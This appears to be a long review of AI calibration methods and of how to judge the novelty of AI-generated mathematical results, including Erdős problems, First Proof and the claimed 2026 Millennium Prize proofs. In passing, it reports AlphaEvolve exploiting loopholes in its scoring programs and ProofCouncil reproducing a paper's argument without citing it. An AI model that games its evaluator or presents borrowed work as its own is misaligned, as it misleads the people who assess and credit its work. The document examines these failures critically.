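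Calibration still failed badly on SimpleQA. The larger model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, but its ECE of 0.399 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 45%. It had trained on problems it could usually solve, and its confidence dropped far too little on questions it could almost never answer.

### When a model almost never says 40%

Calibration rewards can teach a model to use a confidence level only if it sometimes states that level during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three small reasoning models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, though many were wrong. If a model says 95% in 99 of 100 attempts, training will rarely include an attempt in which it said 40% and earned a better reward. The paper proves that the training signal for each confidence level shrinks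 as the model becomes less likely to state it.

After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that the model's AUROC did not improve during training. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82. RLCR clearly made the model better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the narrow range of its confidence scores limited the improvement.

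To fix this, the paper widens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces each response's stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20% of the responses are right, the right ones get 60% and the wrong ones 10%, so the overall average is still 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

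With this extra stage, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. The extra stage also helped four other methods of training confidence, so the narrow range of numbers was probably an obstacle to calibration. An average error of 18 points on unfamiliar questions is still large.

### Whether the number is only text

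Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, object to the whole approach. They write that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". In their view, the model has learned how people talk about confidence, not how often it is right, so any calibration has to come from outside the model. Their objection deserves an answer even though they work for a company that builds an alternative kind of model.

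*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer much better than whether the answer is right, so the stated number measures willingness to commit more than accuracy.

A model's answers are text, just like its stated confidence, and many of them are reliable. The reliability of its stated confidence depends on whether something inside the model tracks its chance of being right, and whether that can influence the number it writes. Xi and colleagues tested both.

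Researchers examined a model's hidden state just before it answered. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They set the weights using 10,000 trivia questions with graded answers.

On new trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, and the probe's was 0.015. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions the probe had never trained on, the figures were 0.529 and 0.014. The probe also had a higher AUROC on all four sets of questions, and the same was true for a second model, Ministral-3-8B. Both models therefore contained much better information about their own reliability than their stated confidence conveyed.

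Xi and colleagues next taught the models to state the probe's score themselves, without needing the probe. They had each model answer trivia questions many times, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on the edited responses. In one response, Qwen had wrongly named York as a European City of Culture with 85% confidence, and the edit changed this to 66%. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with the last three columns averaged over three unfamiliar sets of questions.

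| Source of stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 25.8% |
| Original model, rescaled to fit trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its success rate for each question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 27.9% |

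Rescaling the original confidence numbers worked very well on trivia but poorly elsewhere, so the 2022 temperature fix doesn't seem to have an equivalent for stated confidence. The small accuracy gain came from starting with the pretrained model, since it also appeared when Xi and colleagues left the confidence numbers unedited.

Probe scores made better training targets than real success rates, which is surprising because the success rates more accurately measured how often the model was right. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what its hidden state already contains, but can only memorise the rest of the variation in its success rates. A rival method, ConfTuner, had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar questions (0.815) but a slightly higher ECE, and the final number from the model it trained sometimes contradicted the confidence expressed in that model's reasoning.

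The objection is right about where the correction comes from, because someone had to grade thousands of answers to fit the probe. But the stated number can reflect more than how people talk. After fine-tuning, it carried over to kinds of questions that nobody had graded for the purpose, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

The internal signal mostly indicates which questions a model can answer. It is much weaker at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question, where it did about as well as a majority vote. On mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate. It also fails on consistent mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% chance of being correct.

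None of these training experiments used a frontier model or a task that takes days, where the worst overconfidence has appeared. Developers could presumably apply the methods to larger models, but long tasks are harder because every method needs many graded attempts. CALIBER trained on 30,000 problems with several attempts at each, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's three weeks of work on open conjectures produced only 87 usable results.

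## How to decide whether a result is new

In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures as open, but six already had published solutions. Mistakes like this are common, and specialists who check claims of AI discovery often find that less is new than was claimed. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know in what sense the result is supposed to be new and what evidence would support that.

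### Boden's distinctions

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, set out the usual terms for kinds of novelty in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. For AI, these correspond to results new to the model and results new to the world.

Boden also described three ways of producing ideas. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploring means working within accepted rules to find something nobody had noticed, as a chess player does with a new opening move. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Each category suggests something to look for, although none comes with a test.

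| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| New to the model | The model reaches the result although its training data contained neither the result nor a close equivalent |
| New to history | Specialists look for the result, including under other names, and find nothing |
| Combination | Every ingredient has a known source, but no earlier work joins them |
| Exploration | The result uses the field's existing definitions and methods in a place nobody had examined |
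| Transformation | The result introduces a concept that the old methods lacked, and other people use it on different problems |

Critics who say that models "only recombine" usually mean that models never transform anything. A common reply is that people seldom transform anything either. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that mathematicians mostly make progress by combining existing tools in new ways, and invent a new formalism only when they get stuck. One such formalism is group theory, which grew partly out of the failed search for a formula to solve fifth-degree equations and later spread to many other subjects.

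The reply fairly describes ordinary research, but it only partly answers the critics. An AI system that could combine and explore might do most of what working mathematicians do without ever inventing anything like group theory. Transformation also takes a long time to recognise. Évariste Galois's work on equations became widely available only in 1846, fourteen years after his death, so we shouldn't expect to know whether an AI result is transformational when it first comes out.

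### Searching the literature

A literature search should come first because it can settle the matter. The best worked example concerns the problems left by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. "Open" on that site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

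In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the answers.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Marked open on the website | 700 |
| Aletheia's own checker thought the answer might be correct | 212 |
| People could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 |
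| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 problems had already been solved. Aletheia found five of those solutions in the literature. For the other four, it wrote its own proofs, and people later found earlier ones.

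That left four results that seemed new. Two of these answered only part of a problem, and a third followed immediately from published theorems. The team thought none of the four merited a research paper by itself, although the solution to problem 1051 later grew into one with human help.

The number of apparently new solutions was once nine. It fell because people found earlier solutions, not because of mathematical errors. It fell again after the study appeared, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a later survey, still gives what seems to be the older split of five new solutions and eight old ones.

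Some of the earlier solutions were in places where few people would look. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question.

Failing to find an earlier solution is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists. If the search catches 90% of earlier solutions and it found nine, there were probably about ten, so one of the four "new" results is probably old as well. A proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of the argument first.

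The figure of 13 out of 700 also isn't Aletheia's success rate. Some of the 700 problems were not really open, and the team didn't have people grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker had rejected, some of which may have been right.

Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They read Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscovered proofs and found no sign of copying, but a model's written reasoning doesn't show everything it learned in training.

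### Testing after the knowledge cutoff

Testing a model on problems solved after its knowledge cutoff makes it less likely that the model is relying on memory. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, divides its 398 challenges by whether they first appeared before or after a model's assumed cutoff. A model that relied on memory should do better on the older ones. GPT-5.5 at high effort solved 10.1% of the challenges on one side of its cutoff and 11.0% on the other.

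This is reassuring, but with about 200 challenges in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six percentage points. If a model solves only a tenth of the challenges, memory could contribute substantially to its score without producing a detectable difference.

An answer with a recent date may also have been found earlier. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover solutions to problems that people or AI systems solved only recently. A group-theory problem in an earlier version was removed after a review showed that the answer was already in the literature.

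### Ten unpublished problems

Problems whose solutions nobody has published are a stronger test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten of them in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each problem came up in one author's research, and that author had a proof of about five pages or less that had never been shared online or in a talk. The organisers posted the answers encrypted and revealed them about a week later. In their own trials, the best public models had one attempt at each problem and struggled with many of them.

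Developers then tried their own systems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said that at least five of its internal model's proofs were probably correct, and withdrew an earlier claim to have solved problem 2. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that Aletheia had solved six problems, although two of the seven experts consulted about problem 8 thought its proof was incomplete. The lists had only three problems in common, so the two systems together had plausible proofs for eight of the ten, according to assessments that each company organised itself.

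For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The third batch, in October, followed much the same procedure.

| Batch (2026) | Who ran the systems | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Developers and the public | Aletheia 6, OpenAI's internal model at least 5 |
| June | Organisers | ProofCouncil 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5 |
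| October | Organisers | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the October scores. ProofCouncil is an academic team's harness that calls several companies' models. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, a sensible choice because wrong answers could now lose points. Humanize uses the open-weight model Kimi K3. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, and that GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36.

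The problems changed each time, so the rise from June to October measures progress only roughly. The June problems were also harder for AI than a random selection would have been, because the organisers had tried candidate problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the final ten.

Originality can vary widely within a single test, as the June referee reports show. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. One of them, ProofCouncil, followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and used the same labels, B, T, D and H, but never cited it.

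But the second half of ProofCouncil's proof contained a construction made of six triangles that surprised the referees. A proof can combine borrowed and new parts, as this one did, so it makes more sense to judge each part separately than to give one verdict on the whole.

Missing citations make it harder to tell whether a result is new, because the reader has to work out where each idea came from. In October, the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

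First Proof tests only whether a system can prove a statement that somebody else thought worth proving and that is known to have a short proof. The organisers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. The results are good evidence that AI systems can combine and explore, but the test gives them little opportunity to transform anything.

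### Recording human help

The last check on a result is how much of it came from people. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it was sometimes hard to tell after the first batch which work the AI had done alone and which had needed prompting from mathematicians. OpenAI sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts. The Aletheia team published a card listing every human input, which consisted of the problem and a standard prompt for checking and formatting the answer.

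Having an expert choose among a system's attempts can greatly improve its results. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, an expert who can recognize a correct proof will find one among ten attempts 89% of the time. Aletheia's team acknowledged using its own expertise to choose between the outputs of two versions of the agent.

Disclosure by AI developers is still incomplete. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October but included the prompts for only ten. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that developers announce successes but not failures.

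*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses both problems with a fixed list of 68 open Erdős problems, a budget of $300 for each and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these controls can't rule out contamination, so someone still has to search the literature before calling the two solutions new.

### Comparing a trained model with its base

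Some researchers test the model instead of the result, asking whether reinforcement learning teaches it to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. They give the trained model and its base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many attempts at each problem.

The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

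pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 90% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts, though, the base model almost always solves both problems, and the trained model never solves more than one.

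Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new solutions.

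With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On one easier test, the base model answered 25 questions correctly, but only rarely. It had at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain most of the result.

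The main evidence from 2025 against Yue and colleagues is a study by Liu and others, which reported that much longer reinforcement learning enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites that study but mostly supports Yue and colleagues. Yang compared 20 trained models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

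*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the loss of range is at least partly avoidable. Zhou traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 attempts, all 16 fail in 85% of cases, so training usually has no success to reinforce. Training on other problems can also make the rare successes rarer. Zhou kept the model close to its base on those rarely solved problems, which preserved the rare solutions.

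Some evidence for the loss is also weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered one model's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 and concludes that the method "does not expand" what a model can do. Those figures would be consistent with the model solving 19 of 30 problems instead of 20.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It intervenes on a base model while the model works through hard competition problems, and its subtitle credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions could matter a lot in a long argument. If a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, the model would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raised the accuracy per step to 99.5%, it would succeed in 37% of attempts.

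In that example, the base model could produce every step, but for practical purposes it couldn't produce the whole proof. Yue and colleagues are probably right about the small models and short problems they studied, and Yang's results strengthen their case. But these results provide little evidence about whether a frontier model can find a long proof that no one has found before. Outsiders can't easily run the comparison on frontier models, because developers rarely release the base versions.

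### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask what in the training data allows a model to discover things. They measure the share of training examples that contain a "monofact", their term for a fact that appears exactly once.

The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher sees 100 birds and 30 of them belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 30% chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and colleagues used the same statistic to predict how often a model will state false birthdays. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a discovery, like a false birthday, is a statement absent from the training data, so the conditions that produce false statements should produce discoveries too.

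Let m be the monofact rate, e the model's calibration error, and D the expected share of the model's statements that are discoveries. Among plausible statements that the model hasn't seen, each has a chance of being true somewhere between α and β. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that are not even plausible. Under idealised assumptions, and leaving out terms that become negligible with enough data,

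α(1 − ρ)(m − e) ≤ D ≤ β(m + e)

With m = 0.3, e = 0.05, α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 2.5% and 17.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. That range is too wide to be much use for prediction, and Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are hard to estimate. But the formula also predicts that more monofacts should allow more discoveries, and they tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it.

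In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A monofact in this task was a combination of elements that appeared only once in training. In the genetics task, the model had to find the single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three cell types. Here a monofact was a training sequence that didn't closely resemble any other.

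The researchers varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. In both tasks and for both models, more monofacts led to more discoveries. More reasoning time raised scores but didn't change this pattern. In the materials task, false answers also increased when the test came from the same copy of the database as the training data. Repeating the training data three or five times worsened calibration at high monofact rates, and the link with discovery disappeared.

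A training set with more monofacts usually also covers more combinations of elements, which might be the real cause of the additional discoveries. To test this, the team fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 across 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. But raising the rate under this control also makes the other combinations repeat more often. With no monofacts, every combination appears twice. At a rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. The model might have made more discoveries because it trained more on those 1,000.

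The study is decent evidence that small models can reach specific facts beyond their training data, and that the mix of training data affects how often they do. In Boden's terms, this is exploration, because the rules of chemistry and genetics stay fixed and a recorded answer exists. Chemists may already know a formula that is missing from a database, so even this test needs a literature search.

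### Withholding an idea from training

The most direct test of transformation would be to remove a concept from a model's training data and see whether the model invents it. Aenugu describes a 2026 experiment by Zeng and others that tried this with the number zero. A GPT-2 model trained on language did not invent zero by itself, but it learned it quickly from a few examples.

The experiment is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and can't do most of the things that make today's models impressive. People also used numbers for thousands of years before they treated zero as one of them, so failing to invent it shouldn't count much against any learner. And it is hard to be sure what was withheld, because ordinary words like "none" and "nothing" come close to the idea.

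Training a model only on old texts avoids having to remove ideas one at a time. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on historical texts with cutoffs as early as 1913. The 1913 version is roughly what Hassabis's Einstein Test requires. But the researchers built the models to study how people of the time thought, and a model of that size is very unlikely to derive general relativity.

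A larger model would need far more text than survives from before 1911, or a way to learn much more from each page. A failure could therefore be due to the shortage of text. If the model succeeded, examiners would have to check that it hadn't picked up later physics from a modern preface, a misdated book or the wording of the question. They would also have to record every hint they gave, since an examiner who knows the answer can easily lead a model towards it.

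## What is new in AI-assisted mathematical proofs

Between September and November 2026, AI-assisted proofs settled two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and half of a third. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Because people posed all three questions and specialists recognise many of the methods in the answers, it is harder to say what the AI systems added.

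### From AlphaEvolve to ten thousand agents

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a simple example of finding something new by making many attempts and keeping the best. A person supplies a starting program that produces candidate answers and a second program that scores them. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and prompts a Gemini model to change them. It runs the changed programs, scores their answers, keeps the programs that score well and repeats. Most changes make the programs worse, but the scoring program rejects those using little compute.

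AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and, like Strassen's, works on larger matrices divided into blocks. People supplied the problem, the standard way of restating it as an algebra puzzle, and the scoring method, while AlphaEvolve wrote the code that found the answer.

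Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve often matched the best known answer and sometimes beat it. It also exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, so people had to write those programs carefully.

This kind of search needs a score that rewards partial progress, but a half-finished proof has no obvious score because the missing step may be trivial or may contain all the difficulty. The systems of 2026 overcame this with much stronger models and far more of them. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached a proof after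 about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write it in Lean and check it. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about 100 years of continuous work. Because the Lean version came afterwards, it probably helped more with verifying the proof than with guiding the search.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

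∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here p is the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion, while νΔu describes internal friction, which smooths the motion out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI proved that a blowup can occur under a smooth outside force, which counts as a solution under the official problem statement.

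Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the basic strategy behind recent work of this kind to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They start with a smooth flow and repeatedly add ripples, each set much finer than the one before. If N(u) is the force that a flow u requires, u_lo is the flow so far and u_hi is the next set of ripples, they need

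N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) ≈ 0

so that the new ripples hardly change the force. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) explains that the existing flow amplifies each new set exponentially, and the ripples take over just before the blowup.

A made-up example shows how the flow can become singular while the force stays smooth. Let the nth set of ripples have frequency 2ⁿ. If its height in the flow is 2^(−n/2), its slope is about 2^(n/2), which grows without limit. If the matching change in the force has height 2^(−n²), its slope is about 2^(n − n²), which soon becomes tiny, and each higher derivative eventually does too. The hard part is getting a real fluid equation to behave this way.

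Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had handled a simpler equation, but on similar equations their force was only moderately smooth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found a variant of the method that gives a fully smooth force and also covers the three-dimensional Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster's arguments had significant AI input, and the two spent weeks rewriting what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Tao thought the variant was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof within hours of Tao's post.

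### Where OpenAI's method came from

According to Willison, Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and then set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI was using a similar approach and asked when it had sent the first prompt. He was eventually told that OpenAI had sent it within the past few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

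Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but according to Buckmaster, it did not answer the question about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

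A similar approach is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was already public and OpenAI's model could have learned the strategy from it. Stronger evidence would be an odd choice that appears in both the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof but is neither necessary nor in the published work. OpenAI could help settle the question by releasing its prompts and the dates of its training data. Even if the model saw none of the drafts, OpenAI learned from the rumour that the problem might be within reach before it decided to run the search.

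Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, according to a summary of their paper in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who traces the ideas in the written version may be following a different argument from the one the computer checked.

On 3 September, before either announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers already simulate fluids well, and knowing whether the equations can blow up would not change weather forecasting much. Tao values the problem mainly for the understanding people gain while solving it, so a proof that nobody understands would provide much less of that benefit.

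### Navier–Stokes without the force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup with no outside force. It was also produced with heavy use of AI and has a Lean version. The proof relies on the fact that if u(x, t) is a solution without a force, then so is λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the new flow has the same pattern at half the size, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time.

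If a flow repeatedly turns into a half-size copy of itself, mathematicians call it discretely self-similar. Each cycle takes a quarter as long as the one before, and the speed doubles each time. If the first cycle takes one second, the whole infinite series takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, at which point the fluid would reach infinite speed.

Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof first uses a computer to build an approximate flow of this kind, then shows, with rigorous error bounds, that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao calls this "one of the expected paths" to the result. The plan was therefore known, but nobody had found a good enough approximation and controlled its errors. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also proved unforced blowup for the Euler equations. Tao regards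 that proof as the best understood of the three results announced that day because it has a human-readable version. The Navier–Stokes paper still needed a proper write-up.

### Yang–Mills and uncredited work

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter, is well defined in four dimensions. The Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory also requires a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The mass gap was still unproved in late November.

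A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complain that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work the proof rests on. Missing credit affects the reputations of the people left out, and it also misleads readers who don't know the field, who will naturally assume that any uncited idea came from the AI.

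### What the Riemann hypothesis proof does

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, states Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis in its usual form, that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to a strong limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error must be below about 1.1 million.

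On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after checks that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent programs accept the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the main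 theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate concerns sums like

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p when n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum is a weighted count of primes, and the other terms subtract its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π. When y is a million, this means that the weighted sum, which is about 12.2 million, differs from its expected value by less than 50.

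The hard estimate shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. The next step shows that a zero to the right of the line would make the sums exceed that bound, so there are none. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either. Any major new idea is therefore probably in the estimate.

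### What Claude added and what Alpöge added

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge describing the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov gave a simple proof of a related statement in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The central trick is to count points by building a function that vanishes at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. If it vanishes to order m at each of N points, each point counts m times, so mN ≤ d and N ≤ d/m. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 points instead of 1,000.

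This extra factor is called multiplicity, and finding it requires derivatives. Polynomials have derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof replaces multiplicity with theta lifts, a decades-old construction that turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding case for the primes. Claude then suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to handle a sum over numbers up to X, which means about a million lifts when X is a trillion.

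That suggestion is the best candidate in these proofs for an important idea from an AI system. It uses a familiar tool, but at a length that Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge is also the main source for who suggested what, and works for the company that makes Claude. But Alpöge gives up a good deal of personal credit for a very famous proof, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

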